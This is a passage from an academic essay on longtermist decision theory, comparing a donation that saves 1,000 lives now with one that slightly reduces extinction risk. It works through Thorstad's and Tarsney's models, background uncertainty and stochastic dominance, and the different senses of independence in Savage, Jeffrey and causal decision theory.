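The original calculation assumed 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity survived. But someone who prevents extinction this century hasn't protected humanity from the dangers of the next one. Thorstad distinguishes the risk in a single period from the cumulative risk over many. He notes that for humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, which is ten million centuries, the risk per century has to fall to around one or two in a million. Many longtermists put the present risk at 15% to 20% per century, about 100,000 times higher.

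He uses a simple model, which he credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, to work out what this means for the value of preventing extinction. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, each carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The chance of surviving *i* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …].

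If *S* is the sum in brackets, multiplying it by (1 − *r*) removes its first term and leaves the rest unchanged, so *S* − (1 − *r*)*S* = 1 − *r*, and therefore *S* = (1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is then worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is only four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

Now suppose that someone lowers this century's risk by a fraction *f* of its present level and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it secures this century's value, *v*, and the chance of everything afterwards, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together come to *v*/*r*. The gain is

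*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the donor more to remove but also shortens the future that she protects, and the two effects balance exactly. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is halving it from 2% to 1%. Eliminating it entirely is worth *v*, which is the most anyone can gain.

L reduces risk by 10⁻⁹ in absolute terms, so its value is 10⁻⁹ × *v*/*r*. The results below assume ten billion lives per century.

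| Risk in every century | Expected lives if humanity survives this century | Expected gain from L |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 50 lives |
| 1% | 10¹² | 1,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 10,000 lives |
| 0.01% | 10¹⁴ | 100,000 lives |

N saves 1,000 people, so at a constant risk of 20% it is twenty times better than L, even by the standards of someone who maximises expected value and has no objection to fanaticism. The figure of 100,000 lives in the original calculation requires a constant risk of one in 10,000 per century.

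In this model, a higher risk of extinction does not change the value of reducing that risk by a given fraction, and it lowers the value of reducing it by a given number of percentage points. People who think extinction is a serious danger often assume instead that a higher risk strengthens the case for working on it.

### What changes when the model does

The simple model leaves out several things that could make the future more valuable, including growth. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the 2022 paper, considers what happens if the value of a century rises in proportion to its distance from the present, or to the square of that distance. The table gives the value of lowering this century's risk by a tenth of its level.

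| | *r* = 20% | *r* = 2% | *r* = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| Linear growth | 0.5*v* | 5*v* | 50*v* |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5*v* | 495*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth makes a large difference only when the risk is low, because with a 20% risk per century humanity is unlikely to reach the centuries in which most of the value would arise.

Present action might instead lower the risk in every future century, perhaps by founding institutions that last. If the risk is 20% per century, lowering it by a tenth forever would be worth only five-ninths of *v*. Lowering it by nine-tenths forever would be worth 45*v*, but it is hard to believe that any institution founded today will still be working a million years from now.

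Thorstad also shows that reducing one risk is worth less when humanity faces others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, in a world that would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. On their most favourable figures, this costs 12.5 cents for each year of life gained. If humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $50, because some other catastrophe would probably prevent most of those years anyway. If the programme affects only the present century, the cost is $250. Thorstad puts the best global health charities at about $100 per year of life.

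According to this objection, L may have lower expected value than N, in which case a fanatic and an anti-fanatic can both choose N. The objection doesn't involve any principle about small probabilities.

### The time of perils

L can still have enormous value if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation may pass through a "time of perils", when it has the technology to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control it. If humanity gets through this period, the risk might become very low and stay there. Preventing extinction now would then protect a long future.

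Suppose that the risk is *r* for *n* centuries, including this one, and then falls to a lower level *s*. A safe future is worth *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*, by the same sum as before. To benefit from it, humanity must survive this century and the other *n* − 1 dangerous ones. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is therefore worth about

*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*,

plus a small amount, never more than *f* × *v*, for the dangerous centuries themselves. The next table applies this to L, with a 20% risk per century during the time of perils.

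| Length of the time of perils | Later risk of 1% | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 810 lives | 8,010 lives | 80,010 lives |
| 5 centuries | 439 lives | 4,126 lives | 40,990 lives |
| 10 centuries | 178 lives | 1,385 lives | 13,465 lives |
| 50 centuries | 50 lives | 50 lives | 52 lives |

The later risk has to be low and the dangerous period has to be short. *High risk, low reward* compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The one who faces this danger only for a weekend should do a great deal to survive it, but the one who faces it for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does, and might as well enjoy the time she has.

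Anyone who thinks the time of perils will end has to explain why, and Thorstad finds the usual explanations weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would lower the risk so much or so quickly. Greater international unity, for example, would make governments consider the whole world's population instead of their own. The government of a country with 5% of that population would then consider only 20 times as many people, and the increase would be smaller for China or India. By comparison, the risk in the table's safest futures is 2,000 times lower than the present risk.

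Leopold Aschenbrenner's model provides a more developed argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. *High risk, low reward* objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, although most people who fear extinction worry about new technology. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it. Governments also have little reason to allocate resources optimally when other countries, and people not yet born, would receive most of the benefit.

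Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, because one disaster could no longer reach everyone. Tarsney notes that it would do less against engineered diseases, nuclear war or artificial superintelligence, which many people consider much larger risks.

These objections weaken the arguments for a time of perils but give little reason to think that the risk will stay high. The 2022 version of the paper concludes that the hypothesis is probably false, while the later one says only that it is not well supported. A donor could reasonably give the hypothesis a modest probability, which is enough to favour L. Suppose that either the risk stays at 20% for ever, in which case L is worth 50 lives, or it falls to 0.01% after two centuries, in which case L is worth 80,010. L is then better than N if the second possibility has a probability of at least 1.2%.

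Someone who gives the time of perils a probability of only 0.1% gets about 130 lives for L and should fund N. To reverse that result, she would need to suppose that a safe future contains about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ lives instead of 10¹⁴. Longtermists can cite much larger estimates, and Tarsney has more recently argued along these lines. He thinks a probability below 0.1% for the time of perils would be overconfident. He adds that even a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of a future on Bostrom's largest scale would make survival enormously valuable. With 10⁵² lives at stake, that chance would be worth 10³⁴ lives in expectation.

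Uncertainty raises the expected stakes here, as it did for the earlier population estimates. If a donor thinks 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ future lives are equally likely, the expected number is about 5 × 10¹⁴.

The reply from small credences is correct for someone who maximises expected value, but it reintroduces a small probability that pooling donations can't raise. More donors can make it likely that humanity survives this century, but not that a surviving humanity will produce 10⁵² lives.

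### Tarsney's model

Tarsney built a model to find out how much the case for L depends on such possibilities. It compares two uses of the $1 million grant described earlier. Spending it on global health gives people 10,000 more years of healthy life. Spending it on extinction risk adds *p* to the probability that an intelligent civilisation exists a thousand years from now. Tarsney sets *p* at his lower bound of 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and makes most of his other empirical assumptions unfavourable to L as well.

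A thousand years from now, two kinds of event could cancel what the grant achieved. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Alternatively, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events occur at a constant rate of *k* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is *e*⁻ᵏᵗ, and the expected value of L is

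*p* × ∫ *V*(*t*) *e*⁻ᵏᵗ *dt*,

where *V*(*t*) is the value that a civilisation produces in year *t*, and the integral adds up the years until the universe, or the Solar System, can no longer support life.

In the steady-state version, people never leave the Solar System and *V*(*t*) stays at six billion years of healthy life per year. The difference the grant makes lasts 1/*k* years on average. Each of those years adds 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ = 0.00012 years of healthy life in expectation, so the difference must last about 83 million years on average for L to match N.

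In the cubic-growth version, civilisation spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star it reaches supports 300 million people on average. The volume of a sphere expanding at a constant speed is proportional to the cube of time, so the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time too. The table shows the expected value of L divided by that of N.

| Rate of cancelling events per year | Steady state | Cubic growth |
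|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.012 | 47 million |

With cubic growth, L is better if the rate is below about 0.000135 per year, or roughly 1.3% per century. In the steady state, the rate must be below 0.000000012 per year, and Tarsney suspects that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth could alone push it above that. Thorstad's pessimistic rate of 20% per century would be too high for L to be better in either version if it lasted beyond the next thousand years.

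The steady-state result depends heavily on the low value of *p*. If $1 million lowered the risk by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually supported a hundred times as much value as the Earth does today, L would be better whenever the rate was below 0.006 per year, or about a 45% risk per century. Under those assumptions, the case for L doesn't depend on space travel or an especially safe future.

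Even when L is better, most of its value may arrive fairly soon by cosmic standards. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ with cubic growth, 99% of it arrives within the first million years.

### Where the small probabilities come back

Nobody knows the rate of cancelling events or whether people will ever settle other stars. Tarsney therefore asks what minimum probabilities a reasonable person should give to assumptions that favour L. He suggests at least:

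- one in 1,000 for the settlement of space
- one in 1,000 for a cancelling rate of 10⁻⁶ per year or less, if that settlement happens.

Together they have a probability of one in a million. If they hold, L is 47 million times as good as N, so they contribute about 47 times the value of N to L's expected value. This is enough for someone who maximises expected value to choose L.

Tarsney adds a one-in-100 chance that settlers travel at 80% of the speed of light or more, and a one-in-a-million chance that they surround stars with computers running happy simulated minds. Those minds would produce more than a thousand trillion times as much value per star as the human settlers. With all four assumptions, L is at least 10¹¹ times as good as N. One reviewer suggested that the probabilities of such fast travel and of these computers might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would remove their contribution.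 Tarsney thinks probabilities that small are overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

L now wins by a wide margin, but its advantage depends on very small probabilities. The grant has a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making a difference, and even with only the first two assumptions, its advantage comes from a set of futures with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If all of humanity worked together, it could raise the first probability to 1%, but the product would still be only 10⁻⁸.

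To measure this dependence, Tarsney asks how much probability we would have to trim from the best and worst ends of each prospect before N became better. On some reasonable views, the amount might be 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone who thinks that the grant lowers the risk by 10⁻⁷, and that each of the favourable assumptions is more likely than not, might have to trim 10⁻⁸ or more. Tarsney warns against taking either number too literally.

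He concludes that L wins if we maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities, but that on some plausible views of the world it wins only because of those probabilities. A donor's attitude to fanaticism matters most when she is pessimistic about what her money can do and about how long civilisation will last. If she is more optimistic about both, the case for L depends mainly on her small share of a collective effort.

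### How uncertainty about everything else can favour a long shot

Even the pessimistic donor may still have to choose L after rejecting fanaticism. Wilkinson's Indology objection, discussed earlier, used uncertainty about an ancient civilisation to make a long shot stochastically dominate a safe bet. Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, uses the same effect to argue that people who reject expected value theory must still follow it in many ordinary cases, though not in the most extreme ones.

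The effect depends on background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how much value the world contains apart from what the agent can affect. Suppose a safe bet saves one life for certain, and a long shot has a 10% chance of saving 20 people and otherwise saves nobody. Without background uncertainty, neither bet dominates the other, because the safe bet is more likely to save at least one person and the long shot is more likely to save at least two.

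The example can be extended to include the rest of the world, whose total value is a whole number of lives. This number can be negative because some lives may be bad. Zero is the most likely total, and each step away from zero in either direction is 5% less likely than the one before. This background value is independent of the agent's choice and of the outcome of the long shot. The table gives the chance that the value of the whole world, including the people she saves, reaches each of three levels.

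| Total value of the world | Do nothing | Safe bet | Long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least −40 | 93.74% | 94.05% | 94.14% |
| At least 0 | 51.28% | 53.72% | 54.41% |
| At least 40 | 6.59% | 6.94% | 7.77% |

The long shot does best at every level, including these three. As in the Indology case, a successful long shot makes up any shortfall from one to 20 lives, while the safe bet makes up only a shortfall of exactly one. Even far below zero, where smaller totals are always less likely than larger ones, a shortfall of one to 20 lives is 12.8 times as likely as a shortfall of exactly one. With a 10% chance of success, the long shot therefore raises the probability of reaching a given level by 1.28 times as much as the safe bet does.

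Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must now choose the long shot, whatever they think of expected value. This holds even if they use a bounded utility function on the total value of the world or ignore the extremes of each prospect.

### The threshold and its limits

The long shot stops dominating if we make it more extreme. Suppose it has a 1% chance of saving 200 people, still saving two in expectation. Far below zero, shortfalls from one life to 200 are together only about 20 times as likely as a shortfall of exactly one, and 1% of 20 is 0.2, which is less than the 1 needed to dominate. Saving more people wouldn't help, because the total never exceeds 20 however far we extend the range. With this background, no long shot with a probability below 5% can dominate the safe bet.

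Tarsney's rough rule for realistic cases uses the width, in lives, of the shortest range that has a 50% chance of containing the background value. A long shot can't dominate saving one life for certain if its probability is below about one divided by that width. He considers a billion lives a conservative width for anyone who cares about the total value of the universe, and this gives a threshold of about one in a billion. Once the prize is much larger than the width, increasing it further hardly changes the threshold, so 10⁵² lives would dominate at almost the same probability as an infinite prize.

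Above the threshold, dominance can require almost the same chance of success as expected value does. In one of his examples, the agent is 95% sure that the background lies within a range only 1,000 lives wide. She can do nothing or take a gamble that has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has a higher expected value if the chance of saving them exceeds 25%, and it dominates if the chance exceeds about 25.2%. If it could save 2,000 people instead of two, expected value would require a chance above 0.025%, but dominance would require about 0.3%, twelve times as much.

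For the choice between N and L, we multiply the threshold by the 1,000 lives that N saves. With a background width of a billion lives, L would need a probability of about one in a million, far above its actual one in a billion. As in the Indology case, the width would have to be about a trillion for L's actual probability to be high enough.

Tarsney now thinks that background uncertainty is large enough for dominance to favour real work on extinction risk in many cases. Most of that uncertainty is about the past. Nobody knows how many mammals and other vertebrates have ever lived, or whether their lives were good or bad on average, so the total value of their lives is extremely uncertain even if each animal counts for very little compared with a person.

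He tests this on a donor with $3,500, about enough to save one life through a global health charity. For a cautious estimate, he assumes a 1% risk of extinction this century, a tenth of it from biotechnology, and uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figure for the effect of biosecurity spending. On these assumptions, the donation lowers the risk by about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Todd's more optimistic figure gives 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tarsney divides both by 100, because humanity might survive this century without realising most of its potential. The results are 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is below his threshold, and 3.5 × 10⁻¹², which is above it.

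He thinks that a careful analysis would very probably favour preventing extinction. Even a 1% chance that estimates as optimistic as Todd's are right would be enough to clear the threshold. But the result depends on guesses about the cost of reducing the risk, the future after this century and the value of animal lives, and a donor could reasonably guess differently.

Several other conditions have to hold:

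- The probabilities of extreme background values must not fall away too quickly. If the background in the small example could only be between 0 and 999 lives, with each number equally likely, the safe bet would guarantee at least one life and the long shot would not.
- The background must be independent of the options. Suppose a donor doesn't know whether simulated minds can have experiences. The answer could affect both the value of distant civilisations and the value of the future that L protects, so she can't treat one as independent of the other.
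- The agent must care about the total value of the world. If she considers only the difference her own choice makes, the background drops out.
- The universe must contain a finite amount of value, or we need some way of extending the argument to infinite worlds, on which philosophers don't yet agree.

Tarsney argues that the first condition is easy to meet. To violate it, someone would have to become more and more confident, without limit, about which of two nearly identical totals is more likely as the totals become more extreme. It is also enough to give some probability to a distribution that meets the condition, because at extreme totals it eventually outweighs distributions whose probabilities fall faster.

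The argument leaves people free to refuse the most extreme long shots. At any moment, a person without symptoms might be carrying a new disease that could cause human extinction. If survival is valuable enough, maximising expected value could require her to avoid restaurants and concerts for the rest of her life and wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney thinks the reduction in risk is probably too small, compared with what she would give up, for dominance to require this. If the reduction is below the threshold for dominance, the number of future lives at stake makes no difference, so someone who isn't a fanatic can refuse these precautions.

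## Four meanings of independence

The argument from background uncertainty requires the background to be independent of the options. The original calculation for N and L assumes a different kind of independence, namely that helping people now does not change the long future. Decision theorists also use "independence" for an axiom about mixing prospects, and sometimes for separability. It is easy to mistake a defence of one of these four ideas for a defence of another.

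### What the original calculation assumes

Suppose a donor compares N, which saves 1,000 lives, with doing nothing. The causal independence assumption makes two claims about her choice:

- Humanity is exactly as likely to have a long future if she chooses N as if she does nothing.
- If humanity does have a long future, its expected value is the same either way.

Here, "if she chooses N" refers to what her choice would cause, not what it would be evidence for. "Causal independence assumption" is a descriptive label rather than an established term.

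The assumption holds if an asteroid too large to deflect is certain to destroy the Earth in ten years, because there will then be no long future, with or without bednets. It fails if an epidemic would kill 1,000 people and also bring down a government that guards nuclear weapons, because preventing the epidemic would then make nuclear war less likely too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the assumption could fail for some present harms from AI, because they may make other existential risks worse. The paper proposes mechanisms but leaves estimates of their likelihood to later work.

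### The independence axiom

The independence axiom of expected utility theory, which tail discounting violates, concerns mixtures of prospects. Under the axiom, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, if B is at least as good as A, then for any C and any probability *p*, getting B with probability *p* and C otherwise is at least as good as getting A with probability *p* and C otherwise.

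Anyone who maximises expected value satisfies the axiom as long as the expected values are finite. The mixture of A and C is worth *p* × EV(A) + (1 − *p*) × EV(C), and the mixture of B and C has the same second term, so the ranking of the two mixtures depends only on the difference in expected value between A and B. If a donor would rather save 1,000 people than 900, she should also prefer the larger rescue when a coin toss decides whether her money goes to a rescue or to a library.

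In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais described a case in which many people violate the axiom. In one version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random and wins the prize shown.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

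Many people prefer Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 but prefer Lottery 3 to Lottery 4. In each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries. Without that column, Lottery 1 is identical to Lottery 3, and Lottery 2 is identical to Lottery 4, so the axiom requires anyone who prefers Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 to prefer Lottery 4 to Lottery 3.

No utility function *u* fits the common preferences. Once we remove the last column from both sides, preferring Lottery 2 to Lottery 1 requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.01*u*($0) + 0.33*u*($2,500), while preferring Lottery 3 to Lottery 4 requires it to be smaller.

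People with these preferences can give a sensible reason for them. Drawing ticket 1 in Lottery 1 is painful because they could have had $2,400 for certain, whereas in the second pair they would probably have won nothing anyway. Some might say that "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" is a worse outcome than plain "nothing". If we describe the outcomes that way, the two pairs no longer differ only in the last column, and the inconsistency disappears.

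Whatever we make of Allais's case, the axiom doesn't imply that N has no effect on the long future. Under the axiom, we ignore what two prospects have in common when we compare them. N and doing nothing both offer a chance of a long future, but they have that chance in common only if it is equally large in both, so we have to know the probabilities before we can apply the axiom. A donor who maximises expected value satisfies it whether she thinks that N lowers the risk of extinction, raises it or has no effect on it.

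### Separability

Separability is about parts of the world rather than parts of a lottery. In Russell's notation, X and Y are prospects for the part that the agent might affect, and A is a prospect for the rest. Separability is the condition that X is better than Y if and only if X together with A is better than Y together with A.

On the total view, a known past is separable from present choices. If past lives contained a billion units of well-being, they add a billion units to the value of every option and leave the ranking unchanged. On the average view, past well-being can change the ranking, which is the basis of the Egyptology objection.

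Separability is a principle about how to treat parts of the world that are the same under both options, as A is here. We can't use it to work out which parts those are. If N changes the long future, we are comparing X and A with Y and some other prospect B, and the principle doesn't apply. So a donor can fully accept separability and still believe that bednets affect humanity's survival, while someone who holds the average view can reject separability and believe that bednets have no such effect.

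### Statistical independence

Two events are statistically independent if the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. Learning that one has happened then gives no information about the other. Asteroid strikes and laboratory leaks are probably independent. If they are, and their probabilities are 1% and 2%, the chance of both is 0.02%.

Risks often affect each other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on existential risk from AI, describes two that could make each other more likely. Institutional dependence can weaken a society's protection against catastrophe, and the disruption from a catastrophe can speed up the loss of human control. Multiplying the separate probabilities would then give the wrong probability of both happening.

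Even if two risks are independent of each other, an action can affect them both. Suppose that a nuclear war that would end humanity has a probability of 2%, a pandemic that would do so has a probability of 1%, and they are independent. The chance of at least one is 2.98%. Now suppose that a programme to improve government in poor countries lowers the probabilities to 1.9% and 0.9%. The risks can still be independent, but the chance of at least one falls to about 2.78%. Similarly, an action can affect a risk that is independent of the background. The risk of nuclear war may have nothing to do with how well animals lived in the Jurassic, but that doesn't tell us whether a health programme affects it.

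Independence between the donor's choice and humanity's survival is much closer to the causal independence assumption, but two things can be correlated without either influencing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although the first toss has no influence on the second. There can also be little correlation in the records when one thing does influence another. If governments spend most on preventing epidemics when the danger is greatest, countries that spend a lot may have as many epidemics as countries that spend little, even though the spending prevents some.

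### When a choice changes the odds

The same encyclopedia entry describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He thinks studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he decides not to study. Suppose he values passing at 100 and the effort of studying at −10.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 |

Not studying is better by 10 in both columns. But if studying would raise his chance of passing from 40% to 80%, it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−10) = 70, while not studying has 0.4 × 100 = 40. With these payoffs, he should study whenever it raises his chance of passing by more than ten percentage points.

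He was wrong to use dominance reasoning, which favours an option that does better in every state, because his choice affects which state occurs. We can make the same mistake about N and L.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity goes extinct |
|---|---|---|
| N | 10¹⁴ + 1,000 | 1,000 |
| L | 10¹⁴ | 0 |

N is better by 1,000 lives in both columns. L makes survival more likely, which the entries don't show, but N might also change how likely survival is. The original calculation includes this kind of effect for L and sets it to zero for N.

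### How decision theory handles such choices

Leonard Savage published the most influential formal theory of choice under uncertainty in 1954. In it, an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and the agent weights those outcomes by the probabilities of the states. Every act uses the same probabilities, so the states have to be things the agent can't influence. Thoma notes that tables of acts and states have been standard since Savage, and illustrates them with someone deciding whether to live on a boat. The boat is seaworthy in one state and not in the other, and moving onto it doesn't affect which state is actual.

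Savage's Sure Thing Principle has the same restriction. Under this principle, we ignore any state in which two acts have the same outcome, which is reasonable only if that state is equally likely whichever act we choose. Suppose two jobs offer the same pension to anyone who reaches 65, but one is much more dangerous. It would be a mistake to ignore the pension when choosing between them, because someone in the safer job is more likely to collect it.

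Savage's theory can still deal with the exam if we choose different states. Suppose that studying never causes the student to fail. The columns can then describe how his result depends on whether he studies, instead of "pass" and "fail".

| | Would pass either way (40%) | Would pass only by studying (40%) | Would fail either way (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 90 | 90 | −10 |
| Don't study | 100 | 0 | 0 |

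The expected utilities are 70 and 40 again, and neither option is better in every column. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar repair for someone deciding whether to quit smoking. The states can't be lengths of life, because smoking affects those, but they can be ways her body would react to smoking. This solution is awkward for Savage because he wanted to work out people's beliefs from their preferences, and we can't draw the table correctly without already knowing which states a person believes her acts can't influence.

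Richard Jeffrey's theory lets people use whichever states come naturally. The value of an act is

Σ (value of outcome *i*) × P(outcome *i* | act),

where P(outcome *i* | act) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. The student can use his original table, with 80% in the "pass" column for studying and 40% for not studying. Jeffrey's theory doesn't include the Sure Thing Principle among its axioms.

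Conditional probabilities, though, measure how strongly an act is evidence for an outcome, and an act can be evidence for an outcome it doesn't influence. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, conditional probabilities give taking one box an expected value of $990,000 and taking both only $11,000. But the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and whether or not it holds the money, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more.

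Causal decision theorists conclude that the agent should take both boxes, because her choice can't affect the prediction. On their view, dominance reasoning is correct here, although it was wrong for the student, whose choice does affect his result. Critics reply that people who take one box end up richer. Causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrational choices.

David Lewis's version of causal decision theory uses dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend on what she does. The columns in the student's second table are simplified examples. A donor could use similar columns for N, in which saving the 1,000 people makes a long future more likely, less likely or equally likely. The probability part of the causal independence assumption then holds if she is certain that N makes no difference, or if the possible increases and decreases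 cancel exactly in expectation.

This setup also distinguishes evidence from influence. Suppose that well-governed countries give more foreign aid and are also less likely to start wars. If we know nothing else about a country, a large aid budget is evidence that it will stay at peace, but that doesn't mean that increasing the budget would prevent a war.

### Where the assumption enters

Savage, Jeffrey and the causal theorists can all represent a choice that affects the probabilities of good and bad outcomes, though they disagree about how to do so. None of them requires the donor to assume that N leaves humanity's prospects unchanged.

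Let D(N) be the direct benefit of N, P(N) the probability of a long future if the donor chooses N, and V(N) the expected value of that future if it occurs. Let P(0) and V(0) be the corresponding figures if she does nothing. The expected value of choosing N, compared with doing nothing, is

D(N) + [P(N) × V(N) − P(0) × V(0)].

The causal independence assumption makes the bracket zero, so only the direct benefit of 1,000 lives remains. The assumption comes from the shortcut of scoring each option only by its intended benefit, not from maximising expected value. A donor who gives up the assumption corrects her calculation without changing her decision rule. The correction could count for or against N, depending on the sign of the bracket.

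A similar shortcut can distort comparisons between two ways of reducing long-term risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the total risk into the chance of permanent loss through a specified catastrophe and the chance of permanent loss without it, and notes that preventing some catastrophes changes the mix of those that remain. Suppose mild catastrophes have a probability of 8% and lead to permanent loss 1% of the time, while severe ones have a probability of 2% and lead to permanent loss 40% of the time. On average, 8.8% of catastrophes lead to permanent loss, for a total risk of 0.88%. A programme that prevents every mild catastrophe leaves a 2% probability of catastrophe. Applying the 8.8% average to that 2% gives a total risk of 0.18%, but the actual risk is 0.8% because the remaining catastrophes are all severe.

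People who reject expected value theory also need the right probabilities. Someone who caps utility or ignores the extremes of each prospect must know how likely a long future is under N before she can apply her rule. She may give little weight to a tiny change in that probability, but that is a judgement about how to rank prospects and gives her no reason to believe the change is zero.

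## How dependence between options changes the calculation

Suppose that N, besides saving 1,000 lives, lowers the probability of extinction by some amount *d*. If humanity can expect 10¹⁴ future lives as long as it survives, N is worth

1,000 + *d* × 10¹⁴

lives in expectation, while L is still worth 100,000. These numbers, like nearly all those that follow, are illustrations and not estimates of what any real programme achieves.

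| *d* | Lives from N's effect on survival | N's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 | 101,000 |

As we saw, an effect of 10⁻¹¹ is worth as much as the 1,000 lives, but N beats L only if *d* is above 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 99% of L's effect. When *d* is between those two values, most of N's value comes from its effect on survival, but L is still the better option.

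Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk by enough to outweigh the billion lives themselves. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a change of only 10⁻⁵, or a thousandth of a percentage point, is enough. But a billion lives is a million times what N saves, and spending a million times N's budget on L would lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Saving the billion lives would have to lower it by almost as much to be the better use of the money. So even if Bostrom is right about the indirect effects, and they are all good, N could still do less good than L.

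### The larger the future, the less N's direct benefit matters

If *V* is the number of future lives, N is better than L when *d* is greater than 10⁻⁹ − 1,000/*V*. The second term shrinks as *V* grows.

| Future lives | *d* must exceed | As a share of L's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 0 | 0% |
| 10¹³ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 90% |
| 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99% |
| 10¹⁶ | 9.999 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 99.99% |

If the future is large enough, the donor can ignore the 1,000 lives and ask only which option does more for humanity's survival. On Bostrom's figure of 10⁵² future lives, saving all eight billion living people would count for as much as lowering the risk of extinction by 8 × 10⁻⁴³. A donor who accepts that figure needs a good argument that bednets help prevent extinction to justify funding them.

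Thorstad's pessimistic model has the opposite implication. If the extinction risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect only 5 × 10¹⁰ more lives if it survives this one, and L is worth 50 lives. N then has the higher expected value even if it makes extinction more likely, provided that it adds less than 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ to the risk, which is nineteen times the amount by which L lowers it.

### N becomes a long shot too

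If *d* is 10⁻⁹, N does exactly as much for survival as L and also saves 1,000 people. N then stochastically dominates L, so preferring it doesn't require expected value theory. A donor who dislikes fanaticism might think that dependence between the options has solved her problem.

The same problem arises if we add a third option, M, which saves 2,000 people for certain and has no effect on the risk of extinction. N's expected value is about 50 times M's, but 99% of N's value comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. A donor who chooses N over M almost certainly saves 1,000 fewer people without preventing extinction, so this repeats the original choice between N and L, with M in N's place and N in L's.

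The rules for avoiding fanaticism treat it that way. Quantile discounting ranks M above N, just as it ranked N above L when N had no effect on survival. The bounded function that favoured L earlier, *x* / (*x* + 10¹²), favours N over M by about six to one if the starting risk of extinction is 10%. Tail discounting also favours N at that risk, but favours M if the starting risk is so low that the rule discounts extinction to zero.

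Dependence between the options can therefore reverse their ranking, but the argument still relies on multiplying a tiny probability by a vast payoff. A donor who thinks L's one-in-a-billion chance can't justify letting people die has to say the same about N's. She can still fund N for the sake of the 1,000 people, but on that basis M is better.

N's defenders can also reply, as L's did, that the probability is tiny only because one donor supplies a tiny share of a large effort.

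### A crisis that meets weaker institutions

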